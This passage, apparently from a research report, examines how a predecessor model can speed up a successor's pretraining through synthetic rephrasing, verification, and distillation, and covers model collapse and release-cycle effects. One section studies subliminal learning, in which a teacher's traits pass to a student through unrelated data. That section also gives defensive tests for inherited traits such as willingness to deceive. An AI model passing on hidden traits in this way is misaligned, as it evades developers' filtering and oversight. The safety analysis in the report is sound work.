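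DatologyAI, which sells data curation, rephrased pages it had already selected for quality, so its 7.7 figure combines the effects of selection and rewriting. Su and colleagues separated the two. Their baseline used the best pages eight times. Replacing four of those repeats with synthetic versions raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7, but MMLU by only 0.2 points. The paper's headline gain of 5.6 points on MMLU over DCLM must therefore come mostly from other changes, such as better selection or heavier use of question-and-answer pairs.

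Rewriting bad pages raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues think the drop in MMLU may be due to errors the generator introduced.

Synthetic text can also raise benchmark scores because of its format. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, rewriting pages as tables with a question and answer raised scores on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points, but lowered them on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Training on pages formatted like a test may teach a model how to take tests. Reductions in loss on ordinary text are more convincing, but Kang and colleagues have not shown that they would persist against a baseline trained on well-filtered data.

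### Whether a better predecessor writes better text

The model that generates the text needs some minimum ability, but beyond that its size has made little difference. In a test by Kang and colleagues, text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from the 70-billion-parameter version was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. *BeyondWeb* reports only marginal gains from generators above 3 billion parameters.

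Niklaus and colleagues had Gemma 3 models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems and trained student models of four sizes on the results. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Student's parameters | 270-million generator | 1-billion | 4-billion | 12-billion | 27-billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
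| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

They conclude that generators above 1 billion parameters aren't worth the extra compute. The table supports this more clearly for small students than for large ones. The 1-billion-parameter generator's lead over the average of the three larger ones falls from 0.64 points to 0.48, 0.35 and 0.04 as the student grows. Repeated runs varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the trend may be due to chance. If it is real, a frontier successor could benefit from a stronger generator. A 4-billion-parameter generator also did better than smaller ones on a more complicated prompt that asked for a plan before the rewrite.

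Variety in the generated text may explain why the generator's ability matters so little. All 1,000 mathematics problems that Niklaus and colleagues examined from Qwen 3 had a clear problem and solution, but 115 began with identical text. Only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had complete solutions, yet students trained on SmolLM2's text did better. A larger generator can also write text so easy that the student learns less from it. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), the student's training loss was lower on the mixture with text from a 27-billion-parameter generator (1.374) than on the one with text from a 4-billion-parameter generator (1.453), but the smaller generator's text led to better average scores on writing and reasoning tests. Training loss is therefore not a reliable way to compare two datasets.

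*BeyondWeb* similarly found that simple summaries of web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a much larger model had written from prompts. Much of the benefit of generated text seems to come from packing information more densely rather than from the generator's own knowledge.

Even a weak predecessor can rephrase text well, so it is less likely to hold the successor back than a weak teacher is. But this also means that a developer with a strong predecessor has little advantage over one with a small open model. Su and colleagues hope for a cycle in which better models write better data, which then trains better models. If generators larger than a few billion parameters don't produce better data, rephrasing alone will not sustain that cycle.

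Training the generator for the task may help more than using a larger one. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a 1-billion-parameter rewriter. The reward combines quality, faithfulness to the source, and influence, which is an estimate of how useful the text is for training. Influence has three times the weight of either of the others.

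### How much synthetic text to use

Kang and colleagues found that about 30% rephrased text was usually best, while textbook-style writing worked best at under 5% in small runs and at higher shares in larger ones. Niklaus and colleagues found that the best share was between 60 and 80%. The results probably differ because Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark scores, which the question formats improve directly, whereas Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied text. For a planner who cares about loss, a share near 30% is a reasonable starting point. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text at a fixed data budget, so a share tuned on small models may be too high for the successor.

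Both studies found that some natural text is necessary. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and all four formats that Niklaus and colleagues tested did better when mixed with original pages.

Recent model reports rarely disclose what share of the training text is synthetic. About 30% of Nvidia's original dataset is synthetic. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that roughly 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens come from Nvidia's later releases, which include natural and synthetic text. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens that includes new synthetic text from stronger open models and from the company's own models. Neither developer relied only on its own predecessor model, and neither reports how much training the synthetic text saved.

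### Getting more out of scarce text

Rephrasing may be most useful when good text is scarce. Moonshot trained an early checkpoint of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested its factual recall with SimpleQA.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, 10 passes | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version, 10 passes | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions, 1 pass each | 28.9% |

The first rewrite accounts for most of the gain. For its larger collections, Moonshot rephrased each text at most twice.

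Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested how much synthetic text can help when real text is limited but compute is not. They gave a 300-million-parameter student only 200 million tokens of real text. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much real text. By then, additional versions were barely lowering the loss. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the factor to 1.64, and inserting written explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

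These factors measure savings in data, not compute. At their average length, the 32 versions come to about 3.7 billion tokens. Writing them with an 8-billion-parameter model took as much compute as training the student on the original text about 165 times. That model had also learned from far more text than the student was allowed, so some of the gain may come from knowledge outside the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues argue from further tests that this outside knowledge doesn't explain all of the gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) avoids the issue by having a model write text for its own pretraining without a stronger teacher.

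### Judging text while the successor trains

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a finished model from the previous cycle during the training of its successor, the student. The method splits each passage into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The finished model judges the original continuation, its own rewrite and the student's attempts, and the student learns to prefer the best. Early in training the original or the rewrite usually wins, but the student's attempts win more often as it improves.

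In the main tests, further training of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model raised its average on standard benchmarks from 47.6 to 50.8 when the judge rewarded quality. When the judge rewarded safety, the safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. Further training also produced an 86.3% win rate over the original model for writing quality, but this is weaker evidence because the same 120-billion-parameter model judged both the training and the test.

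When the student trained without a judge, on one of its own continuations at a time, its win rate fell from 50% to 2%, and it wrote meaningless but safe strings of words or symbols. In runs from scratch, training on rewrites alone raised safety from 85.2 to 96.7 but hardly changed writing quality.

These experiments show that the trained model behaves better, but they don't show that pretraining is faster. Comparing 16 attempts in pairs takes 120 judgments per passage, so each training step takes far more compute than usual. The judges were also several times larger than the student, so the experiments compressed larger models into a smaller one rather than using a predecessor to train its successor.

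### The case for model collapse

Training a successor on unfiltered model output can damage it even if every sentence looks fine. Model collapse is the decline that occurs when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's text. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known in a 2024 paper.

Suppose a model writes 100 continuations of the boat phrase, and the next model learns only from these. "Spoon" has a probability of 1%, so there is a 37% chance that it never appears. If it doesn't, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and about 73% after five. Models lose rare words, facts and styles in this way but keep common words.

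Generation settings can speed this up. Su and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Applied to the boat phrase, these settings turn probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 into 0.80, 0.20, 0 and 0. If the next model learns those probabilities and generates text with the same settings, it always chooses "shore". Rephrasing reduces this danger because the source document supplies the content, so a faithful rewrite of a page that mentions a dock will mention it too.

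### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on throwing away the earlier data. If each generation's text is added to the real text instead of replacing it, the errors stay bounded.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose each generation estimates how often "dock" follows the phrase, and a batch of examples gives an estimate with variance v. If every generation learns only from a new batch written by its predecessor, the errors add up, and after ten generations the variance is roughly 10v. If the batches accumulate, the second batch is only half of the data, the third is a third, and so on. The variance is then

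v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 1.55v,

and it never exceeds about 1.64v, however many generations follow.

This covers only random error. As with a teacher's probabilities, more text from the predecessor does not average out its consistent mistakes. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) makes a related argument. According to Kang and colleagues, it found damage in a 124-million-parameter model when as little as 1% of the model's data was synthetic.

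Kang and colleagues' own results contradict this for rephrased text but partly support it for text written from prompts. Mixtures with rephrased text showed no decline, and the fitted curves predict a lower final loss for them than for web text alone. Training only on textbook-style text led to clearly higher loss. But the study covers only one generation, and its baseline was low-quality web text, which a rewrite can easily improve. Kim and colleagues' result is a cleaner counterexample because their synthetic text lowered the loss on the same kind of web text they started from.

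A developer can limit the risk by having each model rewrite the original documents rather than the previous model's rewrites. This requires an archive with labels on synthetic text, including text from other companies' models. Original text is harder to identify in new web crawls because they contain unlabeled AI-written pages.

### How a check can make data better than its author

A predecessor can produce text that is more accurate than its usual output if something else removes the mistakes. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, check a proof, or run tests on code.

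Suppose a solution is correct with probability p. The check passes a fraction a of correct solutions and wrongly passes a fraction f of incorrect ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

p · a / [p · a + (1 − p) · f].

The table assumes that the check passes 95% of correct solutions.

| Author's success rate | Wrong solutions that pass | Accepted solutions that are correct | Attempts per accepted solution |
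|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 98% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 20% | 67% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1% | 49% | 52 |

In the first row, 98% of the solutions the successor trains on are correct, although only 30% of the predecessor's attempts are. The last row uses an equally strict check on harder problems, but half of the accepted solutions are wrong because correct solutions are so rare that the check accepts just as many incorrect ones. Harder problems therefore need both more attempts and better checks. A check of the final answer can also accept faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

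### When human text is no longer good enough

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines what happens once AI systems do most AI research. Much of the measured progress in training efficiency may really come from better data. So far, developers have improved data mainly by filtering human text, rewriting it or paying experts for demonstrations. Forethought argues that these methods can raise quality only to a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best that human experts or their work can provide. To exceed it, AI systems would have to create better data themselves, by thinking for longer about each example or by creating hard problems whose solutions can be checked reliably.

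The rephrasing experiments fit the first part of this argument. If most of the benefit comes from reorganising what people have already written, having a much more capable predecessor rewrite the same pages will not help much more.

Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. A technique that an AI system had just invented would have no such literature, and a few papers would not be enough for models that need many examples. The AI system would have to write a large and varied collection of texts about it.

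Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it. Each step might take 50% longer, but if the slowdown is the same at every step, later steps can still be faster than earlier ones. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

Sceptics quoted by Transformer expect longer delays. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, says AI research depends on many skills for which no data exists yet, such as running very large computing clusters. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI labs, says the work still depends on scarce human experts.

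The disagreement depends partly on whether checking gets harder as the work improves. Forethought's equal handicap is plausible for mathematics and code, where a proof checker or tests can check a stronger author's work equally well. It is less plausible for choosing research directions, where results may take months and nobody has a reliable test. Each generation could need more attempts at that task and let through more errors than the last, which would increase the handicap.

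## Checking whether the teacher has limited the successor

A successor that learns only from its predecessor's probabilities reaches its lowest training loss by reproducing them exactly, including the mistakes. With unlimited text, it would end up at the predecessor's level. Developers can avoid this, and several experiments have produced students that are better than their teachers. But a teacher can also make its student worse in specific areas without this showing in an average benchmark score.

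### The argument for a ceiling

For one context in the text, let p be the true next-token probabilities, q the teacher's and s the student's. If the context appears many times and the temperature is 1, the average loss is lowest when

s = (1 − α) · p + α · q

where α is the mixing weight. At α = 1 the corpus drops out and the best student is a copy of the teacher. Suppose the true probabilities for the boat phrase are still 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, but an imperfect teacher gives 0.50, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.03.

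| Mixing weight | What the student learns from unlimited text | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.325, 0.105, 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.58, 0.31, 0.096, 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01 | 0 |

The excess loss shrinks roughly with the square of the teacher's mixing weight. Including corpus tokens in the loss therefore lets the student outperform its teacher, but any fixed teacher weight above zero preserves some of the teacher's error, however long the run. Dropping the teacher removes this limit, because the best possible student then matches the corpus distribution p again. The rest of the run must still be long enough to correct the errors the student has copied.

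Averaging several teachers raises the limit on the successor but doesn't remove it. If each teacher's error is the sum of a part b that all of them share and an independent part with variance v, the average of K teachers has an expected squared error of b² + v/K. Averaging eight teachers therefore removes seven eighths of v but none of b². A developer's old models probably share many errors, because they trained on much of the same text.

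The argument assumes unlimited text. In a finite training run, even a student trained only to match its teacher's predictions can outperform the teacher, because it copies imperfectly and does not reproduce some of the teacher's errors.

### Students that passed their teachers

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained a network, then used it to teach a second network of the same design that started from new random weights. On CIFAR-100, a test of sorting small images into 100 classes, one such teacher had an error rate of 17.69% and its student 16.69%. The gains soon levelled off. In a separate sequence that began with the same teacher, three successive students had error rates of 16.62%, 16.44% and 16.72%.

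The image students did best with no true labels in the loss, which seems to contradict the ceiling argument. But the training set was small, so a student could match its teacher on those images and still differ from it on new ones. Furlanello and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all classes except its top choice, which destroyed the information about which classes resemble each other. Across four networks, the students still kept a little over a third of the gain. Part of the benefit therefore came from softer targets in general, which help prevent overfitting, and overfitting is less of a problem for a language model that sees each page only once.

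Their language models are closer to the present case. A 52-million-parameter recurrent network had a test perplexity of 71.87 on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, and its student reached 68.56. For these models, the method worked only when the loss included the true next tokens. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the labels added nothing for the image students because their teachers had already fitted them perfectly, whereas the language teachers were far from fitting theirs.

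*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) provides the best recent evidence. Its experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text but as much compute as was useful. The teachers generated text, and a new student trained on a mixture of that text and the web text.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Single model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
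| Student of one 300-million-parameter teacher | About 3.43 |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models, averaged | 3.32 |
| Student of those eight, with 300 million parameters | 3.36 |

The student of the eight models kept 83% of the gain from averaging. It was worse than the average but far better than the best single model of its size. The student of a single teacher outperformed its teacher, although both had seen only the same 200 million tokens of real text. A teacher's output can't contain more information about language than its training data did, but one training run extracts only part of that information. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that separately trained networks learn different useful features, and that a student combines its teacher's features with those it learns itself.

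Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the number of passes through the data had already been tuned for the single model. But the experiment measures savings in data, not time. Training eight teachers takes about eight times the compute of training one, and that is before the student starts training. The models also had more parameters than training tokens, whereas a modern run may have hundreds of tokens per parameter.

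Averaging may also help less when a developer has only one predecessor. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, an average of successive generations beat any single generation. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), however, such an average did worse on a small image test than an average of models trained independently from scratch. Models that learned from one another in a chain probably share more errors.

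### When teacher and student have the same data

A student can also appear to benefit from distillation only because its teacher was trained on more text. Goyal and colleagues ruled this out in their trillion-token experiment by training the 8-billion-parameter teacher and the 1-billion-parameter students on the same text. The table gives some of the percentage scores, including those of a student trained without the teacher's predictions on the 15% of tokens where the teacher was most certain.

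| Test | Ordinary training | With teacher | Teacher ignored on 15% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 scores | 32.8 | 34.1 | 34.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 64.7 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 51.4 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), one attempt | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K, 16 attempts | 31.9 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| MBPP (short programs), 16 attempts | 43.9 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

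The teacher therefore supplied something beyond extra text. But distillation eventually hurt performance on the two copying tests already mentioned, which used long documents and passages that contradict common knowledge. The distilled students had an advantage on such tests at 125 and 500 billion tokens, but it shrank as the training data grew, and by 1 trillion tokens they were behind on both.

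Goyal and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that distillation impairs in-context learning, the ability to pick up information or a task from the prompt. The distilled student stayed ahead on a third group of tests, which asked ordinary questions about a passage, and SQuAD also requires finding the answer in a passage. The damage seems greatest when the model has to rely on the context over its general knowledge or find one detail among many.

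The teacher helped less with copying as the student's amount of training data caught up with the teacher's. This trend matters more for a successor than the size of the damage, because a successor normally trains on more data than its predecessor did. The teacher here was also eight times the student's size. A smaller, weaker predecessor may well copy less reliably, which would make the problem appear earlier.

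### More correct answers in many attempts

In a separate experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter students on 125 billion tokens with Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher. They measured how often a model solved a problem on one attempt and how often at least one of 16 attempts was right.

| Test | Ordinary | Mixing weight 0.5 | Mixing weight 0.9 | Ordinary, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
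| GSM8K, one attempt | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K, 16 attempts | 23.4 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| MATH, one attempt | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, 16 attempts | 10.8 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| MBPP, one attempt | 7.9 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| MBPP, 16 attempts | 31.6 | 41.0 | 40.9 | 39.6 |

On GSM8K, the student with the higher mixing weight solved 27% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 23% for a model trained the ordinary way, although their success rates on a single attempt were nearly the same. With 16 attempts, the student matched or beat a model trained on twice the data. On MBPP, the gain was less specific to repeated attempts, because success on a single attempt also improved greatly.

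Part of the gain probably comes from Llama's training data, which was about 120 times as large as the student's. When the teacher and student were trained on the same trillion tokens, the gain on GSM8K with 16 attempts was 1.7 points instead of 3.6. Doubling the data would also take less compute than running this teacher during the student's training. However, the advantage persisted after further training on reasoning problems.

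The boat phrase shows how a model can improve over many attempts without improving on a single one. A model that always writes "shore" matches the real continuation 60% of the time, however often it tries. A model that samples from the true probabilities matches it only 46% of the time on the first attempt, but 97% of the time within 16. The most likely answer is the best choice for a single attempt, but over many attempts a model does better by covering all the plausible answers. Goyal and colleagues prove that for questions with two possible answers and two attempts, the best strategy is to guess each answer with its true probability.

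### Why the same targets help and hurt

To explain both results, Goyal and colleagues used a bigram model, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Their model was a table with one row for each of 64 tokens, and each row listed the probabilities of the next token. Some rows spread the probability almost evenly, while others concentrated it on three to five tokens.

A learner without a teacher has to estimate each row by counting. If it has seen a row n times, the expected total error in its probabilities is at most

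Σ_j √[π_j (1 − π_j) / n]

where π_j is the true probability of token j. For the four continuations of the boat phrase, this is 1.33/√n, so about 180 appearances are enough to bring the error down to 0.1. For "2 + 3 =", where one continuation has probability 1, the sum is zero and a single example is enough. A perfect teacher supplies the whole row the first time the student sees it, which saves almost 180 examples in the first case and none in the second.

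Small transformers trained on this data showed the same pattern. Distilled students learned the spread-out rows from fewer examples and had no advantage on the concentrated ones.

The researchers then added trigger tokens. Within each sequence, the same token always followed a given trigger, but that token changed from one sequence to the next. The model therefore had to find what had followed the trigger earlier in the sequence and copy it. Transformers do this with circuits called induction heads. The distilled students were worse at learning to copy, because an imperfect teacher gives wrong tokens some probability. If a student learned to give the right token a probability of 0.95 and sampled its output, it would copy ten tokens without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

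The bigram model gives a plausible reason for both effects, but it leaves out a lot. The proof assumes a perfect teacher, and real networks need far fewer examples of each context than the formula suggests, because they learn about one context from similar ones.

It may also explain why copying improved when the student was trained without the teacher's most certain predictions, though this reduced the gain on 16 attempts. With a weak predecessor, the most harmful tokens are those where only one continuation is right but the teacher is unsure, and a filter that removes only the teacher's most certain predictions leaves them in. Finishing the run without the teacher would address those tokens too, but Goyal and colleagues did not test this.

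### Inherited mistakes

The formula for s also applies to facts. Suppose 95% of the corpus's statements about Australia's capital say Canberra and 5% say Sydney, but the predecessor gives Sydney a probability of 70%. After a long run with a constant mixing weight of 0.5, the successor would give Sydney 37.5%. With a weight of 0.9, it would give Sydney 63.5%. The successor trained with the lower weight would still give Canberra the higher probability, but its sampled answers would often be wrong.

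Average loss would not reveal this, because a mistake of this size affecting one token in 10,000 would raise the loss by about 0.00003 at a mixing weight of 0.5. Social bias is passed on in the same way. If the predecessor links an occupation with one sex more strongly than the corpus does, the successor keeps a share of the difference equal to the mixing weight.

The predecessor can also pass on poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. If the recipe flattens the teacher's probabilities, the student becomes underconfident. A post-trained teacher, which gives less varied answers, could make the student overconfident. But some departures from the corpus can be improvements, since a predecessor that has learned to reject a common misconception could make its successor more accurate than the web.

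### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from teacher to student through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
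2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal. It often names cats.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, which encodes the love of cats. On any text, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any text therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves them unchanged. If the two networks started from different random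 weights, Δ is large and mostly unrelated to cats, so the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points. Later work mostly agrees that a shared starting point matters, but does not agree that the effect requires one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small base models and compared each student with controls whose teachers had no special preference.

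| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million parameters unless noted) | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 |
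| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The rise is in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Transfer between unrelated models occurred but was usually tiny, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after so much fine-tuning that the student's general language ability had declined. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer across models than within the same model.

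But when Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text and learn from the teacher's full next-token distributions, the teacher's preference for an animal passed between unrelated models about as well as between identical ones. It also passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different, mostly larger models. Much of this transfer occurred because the teacher gave the animal's name slightly too much probability at many positions, even though the text never mentioned the animal. When the researchers limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply, and almost none occurred from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million one.

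Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They found that it disappears when fine-tuning changes all the weights instead of training a small add-on (LoRA), and that it depends on using the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, the share of answers naming wolves was 50.4% with the training prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, so the effect isn't only a product of LoRA, though it may still be fragile.

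None of these experiments involved pretraining a large successor, and most of the traits were favourite animals. The results suggest that the risk depends on what the predecessor supplies. A successor that starts from the predecessor's weights inherits its traits directly and can still pick up more of them from its text. A successor that starts from random weights should pick up little from neutral text, but could pick up more from the predecessor's probabilities. In either case, removing documents that mention a trait is not enough to keep the successor from acquiring it.

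Some defences look promising in small tests. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced subliminal learning to rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that masking those positions removed most of it. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) found that the hidden signals of several teachers cancelled out, but only in a small digit-recognition network.

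### A test plan

A developer can do most of the following with small models before the main run, then repeat the cheaper tests on the successor's checkpoints.

1. **Train a from-scratch control.** Give both models the same design, data order, batch size and random seed, and tune the learning rate separately for each. Lu and Liu matched data order and seed in this way. Add a student whose teacher is merely another copy of the control with a different seed. If it gains as much as the student of the predecessor, the benefit comes from having a second model, not from anything the predecessor knows.
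2. **Use the same data for both.** Both models need to see identical text. In one version of the test, a small stand-in for the predecessor should also train on only that text, as in the trillion-token experiment. A gain that vanishes there came from the predecessor's extra data.
3. **Measure loss and benchmark scores separately.** Besides separate losses for each kind of text, report the loss for the tokens that the predecessor predicts worst. A ceiling should appear on those tokens first. Choose them using only the predecessor's predictions, because choosing tokens on which the control did well would favour the control.
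4. **Test copying.** Repeat random strings that no model could have memorised, hide single facts in long documents, and ask questions about passages that contradict common knowledge. Ordinary reading tests are not a substitute, since distilled students did well on those.
5. **Allow many attempts.** Record success on one attempt and within 16, over a range of temperatures. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so a gap like the one between 23% and 27% is only about twice the standard error. Repeat the training with other seeds before relying on it.
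6. **Look for inherited defects.** On questions the predecessor gets wrong, count how often the successor gives the same wrong answer, and compare this with the control. Check calibration by subject. For traits such as political leaning or willingness to deceive, add a second student whose teacher lacks the trait.
7. **Repeat the tests after post-training.** Put both models through the same instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. An advantage that disappears at this stage has no value to users, and a defect may become easier to see.
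8. **Lengthen the run.** Train both models at three or more lengths, letting the learning rate fall fully each time, and plot the gap against the number of tokens. As Busbridge and colleagues found, ordinary training can overtake distillation from a fixed teacher once the student has enough compute. In the trillion-token experiment, the copying problem appeared only at the longest length. If the gap is closing, extend the line to the planned length of the main run. If it reaches zero before then, drop the teacher earlier and test again.

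## How much shorter a model generation becomes

A developer runs experiments and prepares data, then pretrains the model, trains it further with reinforcement learning, tests it and releases it. Speeding up pretraining shortens only that stage.

### From a faster run to a faster cycle

Let f be the share of a model generation's calendar time that pretraining takes, and let s be the speed-up in pretraining time. If the stages follow one another, the whole cycle speeds up by

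1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

The values of s below are roughly the speed-ups reported for SALT and LET, and the last column shows the limit if pretraining took no time.

| Share of the cycle spent on pretraining | s = 1.4 | s = 1.6 | No pretraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 5 |

The first row is for a three-month run in a 12-month cycle, where a speed-up of 1.4 saves 26 days. The second row is for a developer whose other work takes about three weeks, as it would if AI systems did nine months of research and testing 12 times faster. The speed-up still saves 26 days, but the cycle is only 114 days long, so help from a predecessor shortens the cycle by a larger fraction as AI speeds up the other work.

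The formula no longer holds when stages overlap. Suppose researchers spend nine months on each new recipe and start the next one while the chips are still training the previous model. Cutting 26 days from pretraining brings every release forward by 26 days, but the gap between releases stays at nine months because each recipe still takes that long to develop.

### Run lengths and release gaps in 2026

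A common estimate for the length of a leading training run is three months, but Epoch AI estimated from 38 frontier language models that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A 1.4-fold speed-up would cancel one year of that growth.

Epoch also estimated the longest run worth doing. A developer who waits before starting can use better algorithms and chips, but has less time left to train. If algorithms and chips together improve at a rate g, the gain and the loss balance when the run lasts 1/g. With algorithms improving 3 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35 times,

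g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 per year, so 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch expected frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. A constant speed-up from a predecessor doesn't change g. By this reasoning, a developer already at the best run length should keep that length and train a better model, so the speed-up might never lead to an earlier release.

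Release dates are a poor guide to the length of a cycle. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) that Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. A three-month pretraining run doesn't fit into a two-month gap unless runs overlap or some releases share a base model. Sullivan (2026) reports in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. But many of these releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of existing flagships, and the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company.

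According to *A week of new models* in the newsletter aicentral, GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first base model retrained from scratch since GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. The versions in between added post-training to the same base. If the pretraining run took three months of that 14-month cycle, f would be about 0.2.

OpenAI's own measurements fit this account only partly. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on held-out code from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, dates the improvement from GPT-5.3, which came before the supposed new base model. Perhaps OpenAI had already extended or replaced the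 old base model by then.

More compute, better data or a new architecture could produce the same curve, so the faster decline is not evidence that predecessors helped either. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small.

The same data suggest that most of the progress in earlier years did not come from pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar pretraining losses, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning.

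### The share that goes to reinforcement learning

Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) therefore gives only a combined estimate for pretraining and post-training. Final runs took an estimated 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. Even if these runs had consisted entirely of pretraining, a speed-up of 1.4 would have freed only 3 to 6% of that spending.

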